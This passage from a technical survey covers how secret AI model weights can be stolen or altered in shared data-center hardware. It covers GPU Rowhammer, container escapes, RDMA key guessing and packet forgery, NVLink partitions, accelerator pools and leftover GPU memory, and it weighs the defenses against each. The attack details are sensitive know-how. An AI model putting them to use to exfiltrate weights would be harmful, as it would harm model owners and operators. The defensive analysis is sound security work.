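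Each proposed fix protects against a different part of the attack. NVIDIA could change the driver to copy every message from the GPU into a private buffer and check its values before using them. This would block the route GPUBreach uses to reach the host when the IOMMU is on, but the attacker could still read all the weights on the GPU.

The driver could also keep page tables in rows far from user data, where a tenant's program could not easily hammer them. That would protect the host and the confidentiality of the weights from these page-table attacks. It would not stop GPUHammer's original attack, which flipped bits in the weights themselves. Randomizing the position of the tables would also make the page-table attacks harder.

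The most complete fixes require new hardware. Stronger error-correcting codes could correct several flipped bits at once, and cryptographic checks could detect any change to a page table. Memory chips could count how often each row is activated and refresh its neighbors before a bit flips. Manufacturers have specified such counters for CPU memory, but Lin and colleagues note that nobody has studied the overhead of many of these defenses on GPUs. For cards already in use, the safest option is to keep untrusted tenants off any GPU that holds valuable weights.

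### Escaping from a GPU container

An attacker may not need Rowhammer if the software that connects containers to GPUs has a flaw. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit makes the GPU and its driver files available inside a container. Part of the toolkit runs on the host with administrator rights while the container starts, so a flaw in that part can let a malicious container take control of the host.

The cloud security company Wiz reported two such flaws, CVE-2024-0132 in 2024 and CVE-2025-23266 in 2025. To exploit either flaw, an attacker had to get the operator to start a container from a malicious image, which clouds that run customers' containers do routinely. With root access to the host, the attacker could read weights in host memory and use the GPU driver to reach those on the accelerators, unless confidential computing protected them. Dividing the GPU with MIG would not help, because the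 host's driver manages all the instances.

These escapes don't depend on the GPU's memory type, so they also threaten HBM accelerators. Unlike the weakness behind Rowhammer, the flaws they exploit can be fixed in software, and NVIDIA released updates for both. Its first fix for the 2024 flaw was incomplete, so operators who had installed it needed a second one. Running each tenant's containers in a separate virtual machine would limit the damage from the next such flaw.

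## How network and accelerator links expose memory between servers

The attacks on shared GPUs require the attacker's program to run on the same server as the weights. But servers in a cluster can also read each other's memory over the links between them. Most clusters use NVLink within a rack and RDMA between racks, and few use PCIe for this. Guo and Tomlinson describe running RDMA over InfiniBand, a network designed for supercomputers, or over Ethernet with a protocol called RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE).

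### A remote read, step by step

Suppose server B holds a decrypted 140 GB model in host memory, and server C, which belongs to the same company, needs a copy. With RDMA, the transfer works as follows:

1. The program on server B creates a protection domain on its network card. This is a group of connections and the memory they may use.
2. The program registers the memory that contains the weights as a memory region in that domain. The card records the region's address range and permissions, in this case read-only, and issues a 32-bit number called the remote key.
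3. Each server creates a queue pair, which is a send queue and a receive queue on its network card. The two queue pairs form a connection.
4. The servers exchange their queue pair numbers, and server B gives server C the region's address and remote key.
5. Server C's card sends a read request containing server B's queue pair number, a packet sequence number, the address, the length and the remote key.
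6. Server B's card checks that the queue pair exists, that the key matches a region and that the address lies inside it. The card then fetches the data by DMA and sends it to server C.

A remote write works the same way, except that server C also sends the data to be stored. Server B's processor is not involved in the last two steps, so its operating system cannot inspect or log the request. *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric*, a reference design from the network equipment maker Juniper, gives each GPU a 400-gigabit link. At that speed, the copy would take at least 2.8 seconds.

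A registered memory region can also be in GPU memory, where the weights stay longest, if a kernel module for GPUDirect RDMA gives the network card access to it. A program that exchanges only intermediate results can register small buffers for them and leave the weights out. But a program that registers all its GPU memory as one region, perhaps because that is simpler, exposes the weights to anyone who can use the region's remote key.

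### What the remote key proves

Taranov (2021), in a presentation of the *sRDMA* protocol, states that any endpoint with the remote key can access the memory. The key is a number, and sending the correct one does not show who the sender is or how the sender obtained it. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) lists leaked keys, overly broad memory regions and misconfiguration as ways for one tenant to read or corrupt another's data.

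Anyone who can watch the traffic can also learn the keys. *Bedrock*, by Xing, Hsu and colleagues, notes that the standard connection libraries exchange keys and queue pair numbers without encryption. RoCE then sends the key unencrypted in each request. Server B's IOMMU does not help, because it cannot identify which machine sent the request.

The protection domain limits the damage, since a key works only on connections in the same domain. A memory window can restrict access further, to a single queue pair. But these limits work only if programs use them. Xing and colleagues found that none of the 13 publicly available RDMA systems they examined used memory windows. Earlier research had found that many open-source systems put all their clients in one protection domain.

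### ReDMArk and the weaknesses it found

That earlier research, *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021), tested whether RDMA's built-in checks could withstand attackers on the network and on servers. By Taranov's count, the researchers found ten vulnerabilities and carried out six attacks.

Xing and colleagues summarize results showing that many of the values the network card checks were predictable. The cards numbered queue pairs in sequence, so an attacker could infer other tenants' numbers from its own. Some cards generated each new remote key by adding a fixed amount to the previous one, and others used weak randomness. Memory addresses were easy to guess because the usual randomization of a program's memory layout did not cover regions exposed through RDMA. The sequence number has only 24 bits, so an attacker could try all 16.8 million values in 10 seconds on a Mellanox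 card or 23 seconds on a Broadcom card.

An attacker who knows all four values can forge a packet that appears to come from another tenant. This requires control of the operating system on the attacker's machine, which a bare-metal tenant has from the start. Forgery is more useful for altering weights than for copying them, because a forged write needs no reply. When the attacker forges a read, the victim's card sends the data to the address recorded for the connection, which is that of the impersonated tenant's machine.

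Copying weights is easier for a tenant with a genuine connection to the server that holds them. Suppose a storage server supplies models to several customers and keeps them all in one protection domain. A customer could guess the remote key for another customer's region and read the data over its own connection. The attacker would not need to forge a packet or control an operating system, and the server's software would not record the theft.

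The studies also found ways to disrupt service without reaching any weights. One or two machines could cut other clients' read throughput to between an eighth and a tenth of normal by flooding a card with requests. An attacker could also use up a card's supply of queue pairs. *MTRDMA* (2026) shows that such exhaustion remains a problem on commodity cards. In its tests, a tenant that overfilled the card's cache reduced a victim's performance by 94.5%. Quotas on new queue pairs and memory regions reduced the loss to 0.08%, but MTRDMA enforces them in software on the tenant's server, so it suits managed containers better than bare-metal rental.

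Researchers have proposed several fixes for the more serious weaknesses. In a later talk on attacks against networked storage, Taranov recommended adding the sender's queue pair number to each packet so that the receiving card could check it too. This would change the packet format, so every card that uses the format would also have to change. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) still describes the keys and sequence checks in the RoCE specification as insufficient. Operators can reduce the risk without new hardware by giving each tenant its own protection domain, registering as little memory as possible and replacing keys often.

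### Encrypting RDMA traffic

Encryption can stop both eavesdropping and forgery. *sRDMA* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2020) proposes a design in which the two ends of a connection share a secret key. Their network cards use this key to encrypt the data and attach a code that reveals any change to the packet. An attacker who has guessed the remote key and the queue pair number still cannot produce a valid code without the secret key.

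sRDMA also blocks replay, in which an attacker records a valid packet and sends it again. Ordinary sequence numbers are too short for this purpose. At 200 million packets per second, the rate Taranov gives for one modern card, they repeat after about 80 milliseconds. sRDMA uses a 64-bit counter, which would last about 2,900 years at the same rate.

The protocol adds 16 bytes to each packet, or 0.4% of a 4,096-byte payload. The hardware it requires is a bigger drawback. The prototype needed a programmable network card at each end, each with eight processor cores, and every packet had to pass through both cards.

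Commercial cards offer simpler alternatives. Taranov's presentation mentions a Mellanox card that in 2020 could apply IPsec, a standard form of network encryption, to RoCE. IPsec adds 32 bytes per packet and sets its rules for each remote machine, so it cannot tell apart two programs that share a network address. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) reports that many RDMA cards now include hardware encryption such as PSP, a protocol from Google. The keys still need careful management. *1RMA*, a paper on Google's own version of remote memory access, criticized standard cards because applications had to trust lower layers of the system with their keys and the cards did not support replacing those keys.

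A switch can also encrypt the traffic, but the one detailed test suggests that this is impractical for weights. In *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues (2026) programmed an Intel Tofino switch to do so. Each packet had to go through the switch ten times for every 16 bytes of data. The system reached 1.9 gigabits per second, so copying 140 GB would take about ten minutes. Unencrypted RDMA writes in the same laboratory reached 37.2 gigabits per second, which would reduce that to about 30 seconds, although the two tests used different packet sizes. The researchers also had to use a weak form of encryption that turns identical blocks of data into identical output, and did not try to prevent tampering.

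Encryption would not stop the customer in the storage example. That customer has a valid connection with its own encryption key, so the server would encrypt the stolen weights and send them. An operator has to prevent this with access controls on the server or by separating the tenants' networks.

### InfiniBand partitions

InfiniBand separates tenants by dividing the network into partitions. A program called the subnet manager, which runs on a switch or a server, discovers the devices on the network, assigns their addresses and sets the routes between them. It also gives each port a table of the partition keys that the port may use.

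A partition key has 16 bits. Fifteen identify the partition, and the other shows whether the port is a full or limited member. Limited members can communicate with full members but not with each other. If an operator makes a storage server a full member and several tenants' servers limited members, each tenant can reach the storage but not the other tenants' servers.

Every InfiniBand data packet includes a partition key, and the receiving port drops the packet if the key does not match an entry in its table. Switches can make the same check where a server joins the network. Partition keys are unencrypted labels, so the separation depends on preventing tenants from changing the tables, not on keeping the keys secret. A tenant who could run a rival subnet manager might put its own server in another tenant's partition. InfiniBand has a separate management key to prevent this, but the operator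 has to set it and keep it from tenants.

### Separate routing tables on Ethernet

On Ethernet, operators can give each tenant its own routing table, known as a virtual routing and forwarding instance (VRF). Juniper's *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric for Multitenancy* shows how this works in a cluster where each server has eight GPUs, each with its own network link. The first GPU in every server connects to the first leaf switch (a switch that servers connect to directly), the second GPU to the second, and so on.

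If tenant A rents servers 1 and 4, the operator creates a routing table for tenant A on all eight leaf switches and assigns both servers' ports to it. Tenant B, on server 2, gets a different table. When a packet arrives from server 1, the switch looks up its destination only in tenant A's table. That table has no route to server 2, so the packet cannot reach it, even if tenant A has guessed a valid remote key. Tenant A cannot use tenant B's table by forging an address, because the switch chooses the table by the physical port the packet arrives on.

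The operator can also assign individual GPUs to tenants. If tenant A rents only the first GPU in two servers, its table needs to exist only on the first leaf switch. But tenants then share servers, and Juniper warns that separate tables on the switches do not isolate tenants within a server. In its example, a GPU can use either of two nearby network cards, one of which belongs to another tenant. If the software picks the other tenant's card, the traffic enters that tenant's network.

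Juniper recommends separating tenants within a server with Kubernetes, which manages containers across a cluster. For laboratories, Juniper suggests environment variables that tell a program which GPUs and network cards to use. These variables prevent mistakes, but they should not count as a security boundary because a hostile program can usually change its own. A server that holds valuable weights is safer with one tenant, whose ports can then all use the same table.

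### Enforcement outside the tenant's server

A bare-metal tenant can remove any check that runs in its own operating system or network driver, so the operator has to enforce the rules on equipment the tenant does not control.

Bedrock, a system developed by Xing and colleagues, defends against RDMA attacks in the network switch. It gives the switch a list of which network address belongs to each port, and the switch drops any packet whose source address does not match the port on which it arrived. The switch can also check which memory addresses each client may read or write, block a client that tries too many remote keys, and log RDMA requests, which bypass the server's operating system. Bedrock requires no changes to the servers' network cards or RDMA libraries.

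When two tenants share a server, their packets reach the switch through the same port, so Bedrock relies on the server's kernel to report which program owns each queue pair. An attacker who controls that kernel can defeat the check. Bedrock also depends on trustworthy switches that can run custom programs. Its developers cite Tofino as an example already in wide use, but Bångsbo and colleagues note that Intel has been phasing out Tofino since 2025.

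Another option is a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system. The operator controls the DPU, and the tenant uses it like an ordinary network card. NVIDIA's *What Infrastructure Belongs in a Zero-Trust Multitenant AI Network?* (2026) recommends the company's BlueField DPUs as the point where operators enforce separation. NVIDIA profits from that advice, but there are good reasons to keep the controls off the tenant's processor. A DPU can also distinguish between virtual machines before their traffic merges on one link. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* suggests using a BlueField DPU to give each tenant its own protection domain and short-lived keys, although it presents the security benefit only as a possibility.

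A DPU is attached to the tenant's server, so the operator must prevent the tenant from replacing the DPU's firmware. Using a DPU can also cost more than using the switch. At the list prices Xing and colleagues cited in 2022, a programmable switch cost $2.70 per gigabit per second of capacity and a programmable network card cost $13.80. An operator could protect against a failure in either device by checking the port at the switch and the tenant's detailed permissions on a DPU.

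### Shared memory over NVLink

These network controls do not apply to NVLink, which lets one GPU read and write another's memory directly. NVSwitch chips extend this access to many GPUs. In its partition guide for GB200 systems, NVIDIA (2025) calls the set of machines that can communicate this way an NVLink domain.

The GB200 NVL72 makes a whole rack into one domain. NVIDIA's *MNNVL User Guide* lists 18 compute trays, each with two processors and four GPUs, and nine switch trays. Each compute tray runs its own operating system, so a program on one tray cannot open memory on another without help. According to NVIDIA, a service called IMEX lets one tray export GPU memory and another import it, after which the GPUs can exchange data directly. This is useful for a model split over 72 GPUs, but it would be dangerous if two tenants shared the rack with no boundary between them.

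NVIDIA provides that boundary through NVLink partitions. A rack starts with a default partition in which all the GPUs can communicate. An administrator can replace it with smaller partitions, and each GPU can belong to only one at a time. According to NVIDIA, GPUs in different partitions have no communication path between them. However, NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning* says that all GPUs within a partition may share memory. Two tenants in the same partition therefore depend on software to keep them apart.

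The operator's control software sets the partitions. It includes the fabric manager, a controller and a subnet manager that NVIDIA adapted from its InfiniBand switches. An administrator can send instructions to the controller or log in to a switch, but tenants normally do neither. In NVIDIA's cloud management software, a tenant can request a partition, but the operator's software creates it. The settings also include routes and addresses on the GPUs, so the GPU firmware and the control software are both part of the trusted computing base.

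### Dividing an NVL72 rack

NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* shows how to divide an NVL72 in half. The administrator deletes the default partition, creates two empty ones and adds 36 GPUs to each. The switch then reports two partitions of the right size, but the GPUs may still report an old or incorrect partition number until the administrator resets them or restarts the compute trays. NVIDIA warns that the change disrupts running work and recommends a maintenance window. An operator should keep the new tenant out until every GPU reports the correct partition.

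The hardware allows partitions as small as one GPU, so the rack could be divided into 72 partitions. But each tray holds four GPUs along with processors and host memory, and splitting a tray between tenants would bring back the dangers of a shared server. If every tenant gets at least one whole tray, the rack can hold at most 18 tenants.

A rack that holds secret weights alongside an untrusted tenant should have NVLink partitions, because without them a mistake in the job scheduler or IMEX could expose GPU memory. NVIDIA advises customers to check whether they need partitions, since the separation provided by the scheduler and IMEX is often sufficient. That is poor advice for such a rack, though it may suit teams in one company that trust each other's code. Partitions remove the direct route to the weights, but they do not encrypt the traffic or rule out leaks through timing.

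NVIDIA also cautions that NVLink partitions do not isolate other networks or storage. To move a tray from one tenant to another, the operator must change its NVLink partition, its InfiniBand partition or Ethernet routing table, and its storage access. If the operator starts the new tenant's work after changing the NVLink partition but before changing the routing table, the new tenant could still send RDMA requests to the previous tenant's other servers. With a valid remote key and a connection that accepts it, the new tenant could copy a 140 GB model over one of the tray's 400-gigabit links in about three seconds.

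## Whether disaggregated accelerator pools can isolate weight-hosting nodes

Moving a tray of an NVL72 rack to another tenant is an occasional job that needs a maintenance window. In a disaggregated accelerator pool, moving accelerators between hosts is routine, because the pool exists to allow it. *DxPU* (He, Zheng and colleagues) describes demand at one large cloud provider, where customers rented anything from 8 virtual processors with one GPU to 96 with eight GPUs. A server with fixed parts often has spare GPUs but no free processors to go with them, or the reverse. A pool lets the operator attach the spare GPUs to a different host.

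### PCIe switch fabrics

Liqid and GigaIO sell pools built from PCIe switches. Servers and boxes of accelerators connect to the switches by cable, and PCIe packets travel between them unchanged. Liqid's *Composability over PCIe Explained* describes an appliance called the Director, which runs the fabric manager and has its own PCIe link to each switch. A user picks a server and a GPU in a web interface and clicks "Reprogram". The Director then takes 15 to 20 seconds to set up a path through the accelerator box, the switch and the server's adapter card. Liqid says the switch adds a delay of about 100 nanoseconds to each transfer.

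To separate tenants, Liqid divides servers and accelerators into groups and promises that users can access only the resources in their own group. This promise concerns what a user can select in the management software. The white paper does not discuss whether the switch would stop a hostile packet sent from one group to another. This gap matters most in Liqid's peer-to-peer mode, which lets accelerators bypass the server's IOMMU even when they are in different boxes. Liqid claims this mode raises bandwidth by nearly 300%.

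GigaIO's FabreX, which Chameleon runs, works in a similar way. A Chameleon researcher who wants four GPUs on one server must reserve all four servers that the GPUs normally belong to, so no other user can be relying on them. Chameleon's staff reassign the GPUs, so the researcher needs no access to the fabric manager.

The same kind of fabric can also carry traffic between servers. In *Scaling to 32 GPUs on a Novel Composable System Architecture*, Ihnotic of GigaIO describes a single PCIe network that both attaches devices and connects hosts to each other, and presents it as a way to save money. For an operator with secret weights, this adds a risk, because a wrong setting could expose a host's memory as well as assign a GPU to the wrong host.

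### PCIe over a network

PCIe cables are short, so a switch fabric covers only a few racks. DxPU, a system from researchers at Alibaba and Zhejiang University, carries PCIe packets over network cables of up to 100 meters and can hold 512 GPUs. Each server and each box of GPUs contains a card called a proxy. The server's proxy wraps a PCIe packet in a network packet, and the box's proxy unwraps it. The two proxies look like an ordinary PCIe switch to the server's operating system.

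The fabric manager writes a table in each proxy. The table in the server's proxy maps a range of addresses to a GPU's box and slot. The table in the box's proxy maps each slot to one server.

The network lengthens a round trip between server and GPU from 1.2 to 6.8 microseconds, which slows reads badly. A GPU in the tests could have about 140 reads in progress, each for 128 bytes, so its maximum rate was

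140 × 128 bytes ÷ 6.8 microseconds ≈ 2.6 GB per second.

He and colleagues measured transfers from the server to the GPU at 2.7 GB per second, compared with 11.2 in an ordinary server. At that rate, loading 140 GB would take 52 seconds instead of 12.5. Transfers from the GPU to the server are writes, which need no reply, so they still reached 11.6 GB per second, 93% of the normal rate. Anyone who took control of a GPU full of weights could therefore copy them out about four times as fast as their owner had loaded them.

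Once the data is on the GPU, the delay matters less. In most tests the GPUs achieved more than 90% of their normal performance. They achieved about 83% with an object-detection model that launches many very short GPU programs, and 82% with one image-recognition model trained on eight GPUs. None of the tests used a large text-generating model.

DxPU sends weights across the network in plain text and leaves encryption to future work. Each packet includes error-detecting codes, but these do not prove who sent it, because an attacker can calculate valid codes for a forged packet. A tenant with another way onto the proxies' network might therefore be able to read weights or forge packets.

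### Forwarding GPU calls in software

A program normally gives work to an NVIDIA GPU by calling functions in the company's CUDA library. rCUDA and VMware's Bitfusion replace that library with one that sends the calls over a network to a GPU server, which runs them and returns the results. Alibaba's cGPU works in the driver instead. He et al., who are promoting a competing method, put the performance of the library versions at 80 to 95% of a local GPU's and that of cGPU at 80 to 99%. They also point out that developers must keep updating the replacement software as NVIDIA changes its own.

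This approach improves isolation because no PCIe path connects the tenant's server to the GPU. A bare-metal tenant therefore cannot load its own driver or operate the device directly. But the program that receives the calls has to keep every tenant's requests apart, and a flaw in that program or in the driver below it could expose the whole GPU server. The tenant's code also still runs on the GPU, so the Rowhammer attacks on shared GPUs remain a threat if another tenant's weights are on the same chip.

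### Shared CXL memory

In *Beware, PCIe Switches! CXL Pools Are Out to Get You*, Zhong, Berger and colleagues (2025) keep each device attached to one host and place its data buffers in shared CXL memory. Another host can read and write those buffers directly, but to send the device a command, it must write the command to shared memory, where software on the device's own host picks it up and forwards it. A message takes about 600 nanoseconds to pass between hosts.

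Zhong and colleagues estimate that PCIe switches for one rack can easily cost $80,000, whereas a CXL memory pool costs about $600 per host and may already be installed for other reasons. In tests with a 100-gigabit network card, they measured latency and bandwidth within 5% of normal. They did not pool a GPU, and they concede that the method may suit general computing better than machine learning.

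It also requires more trust in the hosts. Any host that can reach a shared buffer can read the weights in it, unless the memory pool limits access more finely. An orchestrator, which acts as the fabric manager, runs in a container on one host and exchanges messages with an agent on each of the others. The design assumes that tenants use containers. A bare-metal tenant would control its host's agent, and an attacker who took over the orchestrator's host might redirect any device in the pool.

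| Design | What carries the traffic | What enforces the boundary | What failure breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe switches (Liqid, FabreX) | PCIe cables and switches | Switch settings, which the fabric manager controls | A wrong connection, or an open path between accelerators |
| PCIe over a network (DxPU) | Network packets that contain PCIe packets | Tables in the proxies | A wrong table entry or a forged packet |
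| Call forwarding (rCUDA, Bitfusion, cGPU) | Ordinary network messages | Software on the GPU server | A flaw in that software or the GPU driver |
| Shared CXL memory | CXL links and shared buffers | The memory pool's settings and software on the hosts | A compromised host or orchestrator |

### Two hosts and four accelerators

Suppose two hosts share a fabric with four 80 GB GPUs. Host A belongs to a company with a secret 140 GB model, half of it on GPU 1 and half on GPU 2. Another customer rents host B as a bare-metal server, with GPUs 3 and 4. The fabric manager's table is short:

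| Accelerator | Host |
|---|---|
| GPU 1 | A |
| GPU 2 | A |
| GPU 3 | B |
| GPU 4 | B |

The two hosts and four GPUs form 15 possible pairs, and the operator wants only six of them to communicate. Host A may communicate with GPUs 1 and 2, and host B with GPUs 3 and 4. GPU 1 may also communicate with GPU 2, and GPU 3 with GPU 4. The fabric has to block communication within the other nine pairs, including the pair formed by the two hosts.

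Suppose the entry for GPU 2 changes from A to B because of a software bug, a mistyped command or a stolen administrator password. On a PCIe switch fabric, GPU 2 disconnects from host A and appears on host B. The model stops working, so its owner soon notices, but GPU 2 may still contain 70 GB of weights. If nothing has reset or cleared the GPU, and it exposes all its memory through its BAR, host B's tenant could copy the weights in little more than a second. Neither host's IOMMU would prevent this, because host A's IOMMU protects only host A's memory and the tenant controls host B's IOMMU.

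In DxPU, the same mistake in the manager's own record would cause it to write two wrong tables, with the same result. An error in just one table would have a different effect. Suppose that host B's proxy links GPU 3's addresses to GPU 2's slot, while the table at the GPU box still links GPU 2 to host A. Host B's read requests would reach GPU 2, but the box would send the replies to host A, so host B's tenant could not copy the weights. Writes would still go through, so the tenant could overwrite the weights unless the proxy at the box checked which server sent each packet. Such a check is possible because the packets contain the sender's number, but He and colleagues do not describe one.

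The opposite mistake, in which the manager attaches GPU 3 to host A, is harder to notice because the model would keep running. If host B's tenant had already altered GPU 3's firmware, the GPU could try to read the copy of the weights in host A's memory or send requests to GPU 1. Host A's IOMMU and suitable ACS settings would help prevent this.

### Moving a GPU from one tenant to another

Even a correct table leaves the question of what a GPU brings with it. If the operator deliberately moves GPU 2 from host A to host B, the work has seven steps:

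1. **Drain.** The operator stops giving the GPU new work and waits for its programs and DMA transfers to finish. Otherwise, a late transfer might write to memory that the host has already put to another use.
2. **Detach.** Host A's driver releases the GPU. The host removes the GPU's IOMMU mappings, including cached copies, and the fabric manager closes the path.
3. **Reset.** The operator resets the GPU, which stops any remaining program and returns its processing units to a known state.
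4. **Clear memory.** The operator erases the GPU's main memory, and also its caches and the small memories inside the chip.
5. **Verify firmware.** The operator checks that the GPU's firmware matches a version that the manufacturer signed.
6. **Attach.** The fabric manager opens a path to host B.
7. **Set permissions.** The operator applies the switch and network settings for the new tenant, along with the IOMMU settings if the tenant is in a virtual machine, and only then lets the tenant's code run.

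The reset and the clearing protect host A's weights from the next tenant. The firmware check mainly protects whichever host uses the GPU after host B, quite possibly host A again.

### Data left in small memories

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) shows why the fourth step has to cover more than main memory. GPUs have a few megabytes of fast on-chip memory, called local memory, where programs keep data they are about to reuse, including pieces of a language model's weights. The security company found that GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm did not clear this memory between programs. A second program could read what the first had left, even from another container and without special privileges. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, each attempt recovered about 5.5 MB.

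Trail of Bits researchers used the flaw to reconstruct another user's chatbot answers. The attacker could collect about 2.5 MB of weights from each of the 7-billion-weight model's roughly 33 layers as it ran, or 80 MB in total. That is about 0.6% of such a model at 2 bytes per weight, though the true share was higher because the test model used a more compact format. It was enough to identify which published model the victim was using, and the attacker could then download the rest, which would not be possible with a secret model. They did not try to assemble a complete model from many readings.

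NVIDIA and Arm told the company that their GPUs were not affected. According to TechRepublic's *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs* (2024), AMD planned to release a new operating mode in March 2024 to fix the problem. The attack worked between programs that took turns on one GPU, not between successive tenants of a pool. A full reset might have removed the data, but overwriting only the main memory would have left it behind.

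Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2019) compared and timed several ways of clearing a GPU, using an older NVIDIA TITAN X with 12 GB of memory. Their preprint, *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment*, describes HETEE, a pool designed for isolation.

| Method | Time | What it clears |
|---|---|---|
| Reset through the CUDA library | 71 milliseconds | The current program's resources |
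| Software restart of the GPU | 975 milliseconds | Main memory and on-chip working memory; the rest is unknown |
| Programs written to overwrite each part | About 94 milliseconds in total | Registers, memory and caches |
| Turning the power off | Minutes | Everything |

Overwriting the 12 GB of main memory took 44 milliseconds. At the same rate, 80 GB would take about 0.3 seconds, which adds so little to the 15 to 20 seconds Liqid needs to connect a GPU that the delay doesn't justify skipping this step. Clearing everything is harder because some of a GPU's internal storage is invisible to software, and according to Zhu and colleagues, only a power cycle clears all of it. They also cite earlier work by Maurice and colleagues, in which four of five clearing methods for virtualized GPUs left sensitive data in main memory. As a compromise, Zhu and colleagues recommend combining the library's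 reset with their own clearing programs.

### Altered firmware

A power cycle does not remove altered firmware, because the device stores its firmware in memory that keeps its contents without power. Altered firmware can also undermine the other steps. A reset depends on the firmware to carry it out, so a GPU with altered firmware could skip the reset, keep some of the data and report success. It could also behave normally until it was returned to host A and then copy the next model loaded onto it.

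HETEE does not solve this problem. Zhu and colleagues assume that the manufacturer's firmware controls the accelerator and that a tenant's code cannot interfere with it. When a customer asks for proof of what HETEE is running, the controller reports on its own firmware and software but not the accelerators', on the grounds that it has cleared them.

It is hard to judge how realistic the danger is for current data-center GPUs. The third-party summary of the Fly.io talk by Braun lists persistent GPU firmware among the risks of passthrough, but it reports no test. A GPU that accepts only signed firmware is harder to alter, because an attacker would need a flaw in the signature check or in the signed firmware itself. Until operators can verify the firmware independently, they can avoid much of the risk by moving GPUs in one direction only. A GPU may leave a host that holds valuable weights once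 the operator has cleared the GPU, but it does not return after an untrusted tenant has controlled it.

### HETEE, a pool built for isolation

Most accelerator pools are designed to keep expensive hardware busy. *Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2020) instead describes HETEE, a system designed to protect confidential work on ordinary accelerators without changing the chips. HETEE manages all the accelerators in a rack and can switch each one between normal and secure use.

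In the 2019 design, a small separate computer called the security controller acts as the fabric manager. It configures the PCIe switches through a dedicated management port, and the servers in the rack can reach only the devices it allows. The controller, switches and accelerators share a tamper-resistant enclosure because the designers do not trust the data center's staff either.

In ordinary use, the controller connects an accelerator to one of the rack's servers, which operates it like any other GPU. When a customer has confidential work, the controller reclaims and clears the accelerator, forcing the server to stop its work if necessary. It then connects the accelerator to a microserver, a small computer inside the enclosure, and the rack's ordinary servers lose their path to the accelerator. The customer checks the controller's identity and software through attestation and sends the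 program, weights and data in encrypted form. An ordinary server relays them but cannot read them. The microserver runs the job, and the controller encrypts the results before they leave the enclosure. When the job ends, HETEE restores the microserver and the accelerator to a clean state before either is available again.

The microservers were an important change from the 2019 preprint, in which the controller itself ran the GPU driver and every customer's program, with containers to separate them. A container escape or a driver flaw could have given one customer access to everything the controller protected. The 2020 design leaves only a little management software on the controller and uses hardware to separate protected jobs from one another.

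Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale*, add that HETEE's designers removed the chip a microserver normally boots from and wired the chip's connections to the controller. The controller can therefore monitor each boot and make sure the microserver loads a signed operating system. It reloads that system before the next job.

### What HETEE costs

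The measured overhead differed greatly between the two versions, but their test systems were too different for a direct comparison. The 2019 prototype reduced throughput by an average of 12.34% for inference and 9.87% for training, and increased the time for a single answer by 121.4%. In the 2020 paper, the largest throughput loss on ResNet152, an image-recognition model, was 2.17% for inference and 0.95% for training.

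The slowdown depends heavily on the job. With four GPUs and small batches of images, the 2019 prototype ran AlexNet, a small and fast model, at 39% of the unprotected system's speed. It ran ResNet152 with larger batches at 94%. Dhar and colleagues likewise report more than twofold overhead for GoogLeNet, another small model. Data has to pass through the controller in and out, so a job that computes for a long time on little data slows down least. Serving a language model may fit that description, since questions and answers are only text and the weights stay on the GPU. But the largest model in the 2019 tests had 138 million parameters, about a five-hundredth of a 70-billion-parameter model, and none of the tested models generated text.

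HETEE's extra hardware would have added about 4% to the cost of eight NVIDIA V100s. Zhu and colleagues estimated $2,779 for the controller, two switch chips and circuit boards, and the GPUs cost almost $70,000 at the prices they used.

The 2019 prototype was adequate for measuring speed, but it could not be used to test whether an attacker can cross the isolation boundary. A plain PCIe bridge replaced the configurable switch. The controller's processor could not run NVIDIA's driver, so the GPU software ran on the host, which the design treats as hostile.

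### How much HETEE asks its users to trust

The 2019 preprint presents the controller as the only component users have to trust. *T-Edge* (2024), a paper on a competing design, objects that HETEE's trusted computing base includes all of its hardware, firmware, operating system and other supporting software. Dhar and colleagues object more narrowly that a microserver's operating system may have vulnerabilities even when a signature shows that the right one has been loaded.

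Both objections are fair, though the damage would depend on where the flaw was. A flaw in one microserver's operating system could expose the weights on that microserver, but it should not reach other customers' jobs as long as the controller and the switches work. A flaw in the controller could expose every job in the rack.

In HETEE, a microserver and its GPUs serve only one tenant at a time. This is one of the design's best features for somebody with secret weights, though Dhar and colleagues list it among the drawbacks because it limits how fully an operator can use the hardware. Their more serious objection is that HETEE requires special software and cannot extend beyond a rack. A company would have to adapt its model server, and a model too large for one rack would not fit.

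### Separate paths, one manager

A pool can improve isolation by giving a model its own accelerators and its own route through the switches, so that no tenant code runs on the same chip. This rules out attacks in which a program hammers its neighbor's memory. Unlike two virtual machines in one server, tenants with separate hosts also share no hypervisor or host memory. The isolation boundary also lies outside the servers, so a bare-metal tenant cannot control it.

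However, a pool also adds a fabric manager, which can undo this isolation. In a conventional server with built-in GPUs, no software command can attach a GPU to a neighboring machine. In a pool, an attacker with access to the fabric manager can connect the wrong host to a GPU through the system's normal functions, without exploiting PCIe. Customers reach Liqid's management software through a web interface or an API on their Ethernet network, and Liqid also lets job schedulers control it. A stolen password or a compromised scheduler could therefore be enough to give an attacker this control.

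A pool therefore separates weights no better than a dedicated server would, and it needs more components to do so. Operators buy pools to make better use of their hardware, but an operator that already has one can still protect valuable weights well by giving up some of the pool's flexibility. Liqid divides large installations into pods, mainly because PCIe limits the number of devices on one bus, and a server in one pod cannot use devices from another. An operator could reserve a whole pod, with its own switches and manager, for hosts that hold weights, so that a wrong entry in another pod's table could not affect those hosts.

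When tenants have to share a fabric, something other than the management software should check its decisions. Dhar and colleagues assume that this software may be hostile and point out that it could assign two tenants the same memory. They propose a controller for each rack that records and locks the machines' initial settings, then looks for later changes that would break the separation between tenants. In the example, such a check could reject the new entry for GPU 2 because host A was still using that GPU. They report an average overhead of 1.5 to 5% and estimate that one controller could support as many as 2,236 AI accelerators. The controller is still a research prototype, which they took as far as a detailed chip layout.

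### Conditions for isolation

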